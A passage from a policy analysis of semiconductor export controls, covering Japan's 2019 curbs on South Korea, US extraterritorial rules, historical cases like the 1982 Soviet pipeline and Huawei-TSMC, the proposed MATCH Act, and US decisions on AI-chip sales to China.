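| Japan | Factories would stop when chemicals ran out | Chinese factories would face the same shortage alone | Customers who might never return |
| China | Materials would cost more and might run short | American buyers would lose direct supplies, but Taiwan could still make their chips | Mineral sales, and chips that China itself imports |

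The United States is best placed to deny chips to selected countries because its companies decide who gets most of the finished chips. But it can't deny China every alternative by controlling only what American companies sell, which is why Park thinks it needs its allies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, notes that the countries supplying chipmaking machines differ widely in their ability to apply export controls.

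A ban on exports to one country is also easier to evade than a ban on all exports. If Japan stopped exporting a chemical, every foreign factory that used it would have to find another source. If Japan refused to supply only one country, a factory there could buy the chemical from a buyer Japan still supplied. Something like this happened when Japan restricted exports to South Korea.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019–2023

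In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan objected, and on 1 July 2019 it announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic used in displays). It cited national security as the reason. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners.

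Korea depended heavily on Japan for photoresist, but its dependence for the other materials is harder to judge. DHL puts Japan's share of Korean imports in early 2019 at 94 per cent for fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent for photoresist and 44 per cent for hydrogen fluoride. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim 2024) uses customs data and gives similar figures for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride but only 45 per cent for fluorinated polyimide. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang 2024) uses a wider customs category and gives 21 per cent for fluorinated polyimide in 2018. Such categories mix restricted and unrestricted products. The photoresists that Japan restricted, chiefly the EUV kind, made up less than 1 per cent of their category by quantity.

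Makioka and Zhang estimate that Japan's controls reduced its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, but they find no clear fall for the other two restricted materials. They compared Japan's exports of the restricted materials to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries.

Researchers disagree about whether Japan restricted anything. Younghoon Kim writes that Japan never enforced a restriction and that the possibility alone changed buyers' behaviour. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, say that Japan effectively blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, until mid-November, while approving some photoresist in August and fluorinated polyimide in September. Both accounts could be right if Japan formally refused nobody but took months to approve some shipments, which would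 have been as bad as a temporary ban for a factory that needed the liquid in September.

Korean companies nearly doubled their imports of Japanese photoresist in the month of the announcement and stored the surplus, but they turned to other suppliers for hydrogen fluoride. Younghoon Kim explains the difference with a model in which a company can either stockpile an input or replace its supplier. Uncertainty about future licences encourages stockpiling, while the extra cost of each licence encourages switching. In his simulations, companies mostly stockpile when Japan initially provides a large share of their supply and switch when it provides a small one.

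Samsung and SK Hynix had been preparing since the end of 2018, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. They used less material in each step, reused some of it, and sent buyers around the world. Samsung began using hydrogen fluoride that Korean suppliers imported from China and Taiwan, while SK Hynix turned to another Korean supplier. The government raised its support for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020, and a Korean company, Soulbrain, developed very pure hydrogen fluoride.

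Korean firms kept buying photoresist from Japanese-owned companies rather than replacing them. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from a Belgian supplier owned jointly by the Japanese company JSR and a Belgian research institute. Makioka and Zhang treat this as successful substitution. Younghoon Kim disagrees and thinks much of the trade went round the restriction, because Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time as Belgium's exports to South Korea. Excluding imports from Belgium, Japan still supplied an average of about 94 per cent of Korea's photoresist imports over the next 18 months.

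Chip production doesn't seem to have suffered much. ETNews reported no setback after 100 days, and Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the Korean chip industry's profits between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. Makioka and Zhang did find a fall in Korean chip exports at the end of 2019, but demand for memory was weak worldwide and they consider the evidence inconclusive. They also estimate that Korean imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, possibly because companies postponed orders while they were unsure whether they could get the chemicals they needed. But a few expensive machines can change one quarter's figures a great deal.

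The evidence on Japan's own losses is mixed. Shares in two of its hydrogen fluoride producers fell by 20 and 16 per cent in the first weeks. But Japanese companies redirected exports to the United States, and Makioka and Zhang find no resulting fall in Japan's production of chip-related goods. The loss of trust may have mattered more. DuPont announced a photoresist plant in South Korea, and by 2021 Korean companies depended less on Japan for chip materials, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Korean Firms Navigate Japanese Export Restrictions* (2021).

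Japan had already relaxed the photoresist rules in December 2019, allowing companies to obtain licences covering three years of shipments (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). The two governments settled the rest of the dispute in March 2023, agreeing that Japan would lift its restrictions and South Korea would drop its complaint at the World Trade Organization (DW, 2023, *Japan ends export curbs on South Korea as relations thaw*). Japan returned South Korea to its preferred list that July.

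Japan singled out South Korea without interrupting supplies to other countries. But it never tested its strongest chokepoint, EUV photoresist, because it began approving photoresist exports within about a month. Korean companies coped with a temporary loss of hydrogen fluoride, for which China was already a major supplier. It is unknown whether they could have survived a year without EUV photoresist, but their continued reliance on Japan suggests that would have been much harder.

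### Countries with nothing to withhold

A handful of countries could therefore undermine a rival's chip supply by peaceful means if they were motivated enough, but most could not. A government whose companies make none of the essential inputs has nothing to withhold, however much it wants to hurt its rival.

The number of countries with a chokepoint is uncertain. In Lin's figures, mostly from around 2021, one Austrian company had 83 per cent of the market for machines that bond and align wafers, and Singapore had 98 per cent for one kind of assembly machine. Britain's Arm, which is Japanese-owned, had 43 per cent of the market for ready-made circuit designs. Some of these products are probably easier to replace than EUV machines, but market shares alone don't show how long replacing them would take. Many chipmakers recognised Ukraine's importance as a neon supplier only when the supply failed.

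Countries that make none of the inputs may still be able to close a supply route. Malaysia could inspect servers passing through its ports or stop its data centres from renting chips to Chinese customers. That would inconvenience the buyers, but they could move their business to a country that hadn't done the same.

Far fewer countries qualify if "undermine" means denying chips to one rival while keeping one's own supply. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could seriously damage China's domestic chip production, but they don't control who buys Nvidia's chips. The United States does, but if it refused to sell to China, China could buy Korean memory and Dutch or Japanese machines to make more of its own chips. To prevent this without its allies' consent, the United States would need legal power over what foreign companies sell.

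## Can one country's law bind chip suppliers in other countries?

The United States claims legal power over many goods that foreign companies make abroad, including nearly all advanced chips and most of the machines that make them. Foreign companies usually obey because they need American technology, customers or banks, but their governments are harder to pressure. In 1982 the United States used this power against companies in Western Europe. Their governments told them to ignore it, and the United States gave up after five months. In 2020 it got what it wanted in four months when it used the power against a Taiwanese company whose government didn't resist.

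### How American law reaches foreign goods

Anyone who exports goods from the United States has to follow American export law. Four other rules carry that law abroad.

The minimum-content rule applies American law to a foreign product if controlled American parts, software and technology make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 per cent for most products bound for China.

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the product

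If a $200 million machine contains $40 million of controlled American parts, those parts make up 20 per cent of its value, which is below the threshold, so its maker could ship it without US permission. BIS can lower the threshold for particular goods, even to zero, in which case a single American component is enough to bring the product under US export controls.

In 2019, ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine fell below the threshold, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article. The US government couldn't simply forbid the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch export licence lapsed.

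The foreign direct product rule covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from American technology, whether or not the goods contain American parts. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with no American components can count as a product of American technology if TSMC deposited one of its layers with a machine from the American company Applied Materials. BIS limits the rule to particular products, buyers and destinations, because it would otherwise cover much of the world's electronics.

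In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. The rule also counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which, as CSIS points out, covers practically every chip. A Dutch machine with a Taiwanese chip in its control unit could therefore need an American licence, but BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls.

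Putting a company on the Entity List does not by itself bring more goods under American law. But BIS can attach a version of the foreign direct product rule to a listed company, so that the restriction also covers foreign goods made with American technology.

Since October 2022, the fourth rule has required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when everything they work with is foreign. Earlier versions dealt with weapons of mass destruction. BIS extended the rule by reasoning that advanced chips could support the development of such weapons, which CSIS calls a novel interpretation. In October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

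### Why foreign companies obey

Washington can fine a foreign company, seize its property in the United States, or forbid others to supply it with American technology, even though American police can't stop a shipment at a Dutch factory. TSMC would struggle without American machines and design software, and it earns well over half its revenue from North American customers. ASML gets light sources for its machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

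In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei after a 2020 change to the foreign direct product rule. Seagate had believed the rule didn't cover the drives, although its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate runs its business from California, so it was easier to penalize than a company with little business in the United States.

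American banks add to the pressure, because international payments in dollars usually pass through them. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to comply. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and it was not willing to lose them for one gas field. These financial sanctions reached further than export controls, but the case suggests that a company may obey the United States against the wishes of its own government.

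Threatening to cut off American technology has little effect on a Chinese supplier that already expects to lose it, and gives every other supplier a reason to design American parts out of its products. A complete cutoff is also hard to use against a company that nobody can replace. If Washington imposed one on ASML, ASML couldn't supply EUV machines to TSMC or Intel, and American chip designers would suffer too. A narrower threat, such as forbidding Cymer's light sources in machines bound for China, is easier to believe.

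### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s several European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Many of the turbines depended on designs and rotors from the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences.

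The European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they resented that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviets. Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to forbid several companies to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors, and the West German and Italian governments also backed their manufacturers. A Dutch court rejected the US government's claim to jurisdiction and told the subsidiary of another Texan company to deliver the seismic equipment it had promised.

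Washington responded by barring the companies that shipped equipment from receiving some or all American exports, but they kept shipping it. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, announcing that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc and strengthen common controls. France denied being party to any agreement. Gas from the pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984.

American technology was important to the gas pipeline, so the United States could obstruct the project to some extent. But General Electric had already delivered some rotors, and a French company could make more under licence. The companies were also under orders from the governments of the countries where they had their factories. To win, the United States would have had to keep punishing large industrial companies in four allied countries until those governments gave in, and it wasn't willing to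 do that over a pipeline.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

Members of CoCom, the Cold War export committee, had to approve each change to the lists of forbidden goods unanimously. This gave American controls a much wider reach than the United States could have achieved alone, but it left enforcement to each member's officials, acting under their own country's law.

In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sent four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described simpler machines that CoCom allowed, and neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian government noticed. In late 1985 an employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal reported it to CoCom. When the Americans raised the matter, Japan at first found no violation.

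The scandal became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees, lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading branch. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg branch for three years, but it punished the parent companies only by excluding them from most American government contracts.

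American pressure improved Japanese enforcement because Toshiba had a large American market to lose, but it came several years too late to stop the sale of the machines. Governments had already agreed on rules that covered the sale, which went ahead because two of those governments didn't check what their companies were exporting.

### Cutting Huawei off from TSMC, 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei designed its own phone processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC concluded that the chips contained too little American content to need a licence, so it kept supplying Huawei.

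BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. In August it widened the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei couldn't buy those off the shelf. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended shipments by the 14 September deadline. Huawei stockpiled chips in the meantime.

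Huawei accounted for around a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's revenue rose by about 25 per cent in 2020. The Taiwanese government, which relies on American military support, didn't order TSMC to keep supplying a Chinese company. Both circumstances made it much easier for TSMC to obey American export controls than it had been for European turbine makers in 1982.

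Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China with foreign machines. The United States had cut off Huawei's supply of finished chips almost on its own, but the result depended on who supplied SMIC's machines.

### Chipmaking machines, 2022–2024

The October 2022 controls restricted American machines and staff before any ally had agreed to do the same. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories, and one of them, Lam Research, expected to lose at least $2 billion of sales in 2023. An American official quoted by CSIS admitted that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries didn't join.

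In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, but the three governments never published its text. The Netherlands and Japan then each wrote their own rules. The Dutch required export licences for ASML's better immersion machines. These are deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. China bought heavily in the months before the two countries' rules took effect.

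The rules also left gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the understanding would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped Chinese factories, create lists of forbidden buyers, or stop companies from supplying parts to Chinese toolmakers. Reuters later reported that Japan would not refuse licences by default.

The United States acted alone again in October 2023, when it lowered the minimum-content threshold to zero for some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. The rule covered two ASML models that the Dutch didn't yet control. It didn't apply if the exporting country had its own control on the machine, so the Dutch could regain authority over licensing by adopting one. They did, and in September 2024 ASML said that licensing for both models would move from Washington to The Hague, according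 to Amuse on X. The unilateral rule helped produce an allied one, but this took almost a year and covered only two models.

### The problem of backfilling

Backfilling happens when a foreign competitor makes a sale that an embargo forbids a country's own companies to make. If American companies withhold 100 machines from China, and Japanese companies supply 60 and Chinese companies supply 15, China goes without 25. The American companies have still lost 100 sales, and their competitors have more money for research.

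ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, substantially increased sales to restricted Chinese companies as American rules tightened, according to a House committee report described in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). In 2024, 70 per cent of the advanced immersion machines ASML sold went to China, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

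These figures overstate backfilling in lithography, where ASML has no American competitor to take sales from. Its buyers expected allied rules to tighten and bought machines that those rules still allowed. Deposition and etching machines fit the definition of backfilling better, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in those markets. But the American toolmakers also kept selling to China, and were among the five companies that together sold $38 billion of equipment there in 2024.

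Chinese companies are also supplying replacements for restricted tools. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. An agreement among allies can stop foreign companies from supplying replacements, but it can't stop Chinese companies, and it may help them expand faster by removing their competition.

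### Why servicing matters

A ban on new machines doesn't stop Chinese factories from using the ones they already have. By one estimate in the same article, they had at least 340 DUV machines in 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips by exposing each wafer several times. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with a usual 80 per cent. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers for each usable chip, in addition to making the extra exposures, so an idle machine reduces its output more than it would elsewhere.

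Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate them, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers aren't allowed to do this at China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese ones are. Some experts cited in the article think the machines would stop working within a year without service. If they are right, a servicing ban could reduce the value of equipment China already owns, which earlier export controls couldn't do.

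ChinaTalk doubts that ending foreign servicing of chipmaking machines in China would achieve much, because most of the engineers who do this work are Chinese, and Chinese factories could hire them if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Parts would be harder to replace. For example, a DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, and the main suppliers are Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might replace these suppliers, as might the unauthorised workshops that copy parts. Production would probably fall, but nobody has a good estimate of how far.

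A ban could also give Chinese engineers a reason to take the machines apart. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects the machines to go to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and study the machines' data. China can dismantle a machine today, but it would then lose ASML's help with it.

### What allied governments can do under their own laws

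If the allies adopted the same rules as the United States, Washington wouldn't need to extend its law to their companies. CSIS compared American powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can single out China and cover some goods made abroad | Can add goods to their lists, but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
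| Named buyers | Can restrict almost any foreign organisation through the Entity List | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower lists; EU countries must use sanctions law |
| Intended use | Restricts goods for advanced chipmaking in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | Restricts citizens and companies that help advanced chipmaking in China | Export laws cover only weapons of mass destruction; South Korea and Taiwan have other laws that restrict some help |

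Allied export control systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons. The main agreement for technology with both civilian and military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires every member, including Russia, to consent to each new item on its control list. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out targeting any one country.

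Governments can act outside these agreements. EU law lets a member state control an unlisted product for reasons of public security, and the Dutch used that provision for chipmaking machines in 2023. The Dutch and Japanese rules of that year showed that a lack of legal authority alone doesn't explain why allies haven't matched the United States, though it explains some of the difference in the form their controls take. A Dutch minister who wanted to ban all sales to SMIC would have to find a sanctions law that applied, whereas BIS can put SMIC on a list. Parliaments can pass new laws, but none of these governments has seemed eager to ask for one.

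### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would set a deadline for resolving this disagreement. U.S. officials would first list the machines and Chinese factories to cover. They would then ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to stop selling the machines to China, and to stop selling to or servicing the listed factories.

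Allies would have 150 days after the act became law to comply. Officials could extend this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking concrete steps to comply. After that, the Commerce Department would control the ally's machines itself, either directly or by restricting American components. The bill applies to machines with any American content and to those with chips made using American technology, so it would cover almost every modern machine. Washington could lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China, such as Samsung's, could still get machines.

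In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which would expire after five years.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| When American controls on allied machines follow | If officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially undermine national security | Unless officials certify that all allied suppliers have matched |

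The House version is slower but gives the president less discretion. Under the Senate version, a president who didn't want a quarrel with the Dutch could avoid certifying that diplomacy had failed. He would miss the deadline, but the controls on Dutch machines would lack the certification they require.

#### The sponsors' case

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that China can't make advanced chips without foreign machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicts in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China probably won't be able to make them without those machines for years. The sponsors also want equal treatment for American toolmakers, which aren't allowed to do servicing that their competitors are paid for.

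The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies from buying machines for an old factory and moving them to an advanced one. Current rules focus largely on individual plants, while the bill as introduced would cover everything that five Chinese chip companies own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). In an interview cited by IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Republican congressman John Moolenaar responded to concerns about ASML's sales by arguing that China will use the company's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

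This last point is reasonable, since China is trying to replace ASML whether or not ASML keeps selling. But a ban could still make China succeed sooner, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that it would, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025.

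#### The European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands would "not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if it passed.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own industry to protect, including ASML's supplier Zeiss. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supplies worldwide, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The second worry has some basis, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, a mature type common in cars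 and household electronics, and needs DUV machines to expand production.

The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. He also said that existing European controls have "no leakage". That may well be true, but the Americans object to sales and servicing that those controls allow.

A French minister warned that the EU would "have a response" if the MATCH Act hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels for a possible trade confrontation. The EU could forbid European companies to obey the act, as it did with US sanctions on Iran, but ASML would then have to break either European or American law. Under a 2023 law against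 economic coercion, the EU could also impose tariffs or shut American companies out of public contracts, which would put the cost on the United States without forcing that choice on ASML. European governments also fear Chinese retaliation if they give in to the United States.

#### The defence bill

*New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act seemed unlikely to pass until November 2026, when a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips strengthened supporters of tighter controls. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which almost always becomes law. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said on 25 November that they expected it to be included. Congress had not decided by early December, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump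 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Even if the act passes, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively to apply it, and Trump has wanted good relations with China. Sjoerdsma was evidently counting on that discretion when he said it was up to the administration whether to implement the act.

### Acting alone on chips and on machines

The United States can enforce most of an embargo on finished AI chips alone, because TSMC can't make them without American equipment. It has to apply its law abroad even to American brands, because an Nvidia chip can travel from a Taiwanese factory to an Asian server builder without entering the United States. The Huawei case suggests that TSMC will obey quickly, at least while other customers want its capacity and Taiwan's government doesn't object. American law would be much harder to enforce if Taiwan's government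 ordered TSMC to keep selling, though that government has strong reasons not to.

Chipmaking machines are harder to restrict, because a purely American ban doesn't cover lithography and leaves Japanese and Chinese competitors free to sell the rest. If the United States extended its law to ASML and Tokyo Electron, the companies would probably comply. Both depend on American technology, and Total gave in under similar pressure. But Washington would also face a reaction from the Dutch and Japanese governments. Such a reaction made it back down in 1982, and it has mostly avoided another since by granting exemptions and negotiating.

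Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines are connected, because China can use imported machines to make its own chips. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, but three years later it had a processor from SMIC, made on equipment that American law hadn't kept out. The United States can therefore deny China foreign chips on its own for as long as it likes, but doing so achieves less the more chips China can make on Dutch and Japanese machines.

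## Has the United States used the powers it has?

The United States has used only some of its powers, and not consistently. Since October 2022 it could have blocked all sales of American AI chips to China, but it has always allowed sales of some weaker ones, and in January 2026 it became willing to license much stronger ones. It could also have required licences for chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rented them, but it didn't do so until November 2026.

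### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. To keep selling to China, Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its computing speed the same and called the result the A800. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100. Slower connections make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around this.

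In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion. It combined a chip's total processing performance with a new measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

This prevents a company from splitting a powerful design into several small chips that each score below the limit. BIS also created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "grey zone" of chips that companies could sell only after notifying the government. To stop buyers from getting round the rules through third countries, it extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, but not to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand.

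Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H100 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can answer its users, so the H20 was much more useful than its score suggests. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H20 outperformed most AI chips that Chinese companies could make in volume, and that Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's software.

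None of these sales broke the rules. BIS chose limits that allowed sales of weaker chips, though it could have restricted every data-centre processor.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, requiring licences for the most advanced AI chips almost everywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no limit on the number of chips they could have. China and the other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, as did their companies anywhere in the world. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million points of total processing performance, enough for about 50,000 H100s, and could double it by making security commitments to Washington.

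Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Foreign governments had complained too. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the European Commission thought the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, and that Nvidia and AMD warned that some buyers would turn to China.

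These were serious objections to restricting more than a hundred countries in order to stop leaks through a few. But the administration promised a replacement and didn't produce one for 18 months. In the meantime it relied on older rules and warnings. In May 2025, BIS told companies that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List.

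A year later BIS (2026) issued guidance clarifying that exporters still needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But BIS also assured "bona fide operators" of data centres that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, pointed out that BIS hadn't defined "bona fide operators".

### The H20, the B30A and the H200

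The administration let sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 resume in July 2025, three months after restricting them. According to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued at the time that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, while some officials objected in private.

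John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disagreed. He wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could then make, especially in memory. Tencent had also reportedly trained a large model on enough H20s to count as a supercomputer under American rules, which restrict supercomputers more tightly. Chinese chips are unlikely to have improved enough in three months to explain the reversal, and the reported deal over critical minerals better explains its timing.

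In August Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Nvidia also hoped to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. The White House refused in November, but on 8 December Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200, from the previous generation, in return for 25 per cent.

The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100. By BIS's measure, Washington was now willing to sell a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the one it had banned in April. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 was just above the score of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900. According to BIS, besides meeting conditions on supply, volume and testing, applicants had to list any of the chips' remote users whose headquarters or parent companies were in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

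Congress had the power to stop this but didn't use it. Four days before Trump's announcement, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required BIS, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip stronger than those already allowed. A day earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Congress planned to drop limits on foreign chip sales from the annual defence bill, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

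The 25 per cent fee makes refusing a licence less attractive to the government, although it doesn't make the chip any less useful to a Chinese military laboratory. Refusal used to cost the government only the tax on Nvidia's profit. If an H200 sells for $30,000, refusal now also costs $7,500 in fees for each chip.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licence records. Companies asked to send China about 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the approvals covered 21 applications and ran to 11 May.

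Even if all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide about 13.9 billion points of processing performance, nearly 18 times the default allowance the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country such as Malaysia.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by Outlook India (2026), called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the national security risk. The Pentagon and Commerce treated the same companies very differently, although the list does not itself ban exports and being on it doesn't prove that a company would give its chips to the army.

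An approval is only permission to ship. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Reuters reported in May that none had arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. According to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, the records list large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

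The policy has probably added little to China's compute so far, but Washington can't take much credit for that, since it had agreed to the sales. Nvidia blamed some of the delay on a licensing process that took more than half a year, and Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying. The 879,868 approvals are the better measure of how willing the United States was to deny the chips.

### Megaspeed and the power to blacklist

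Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, but the allegation is unproven.

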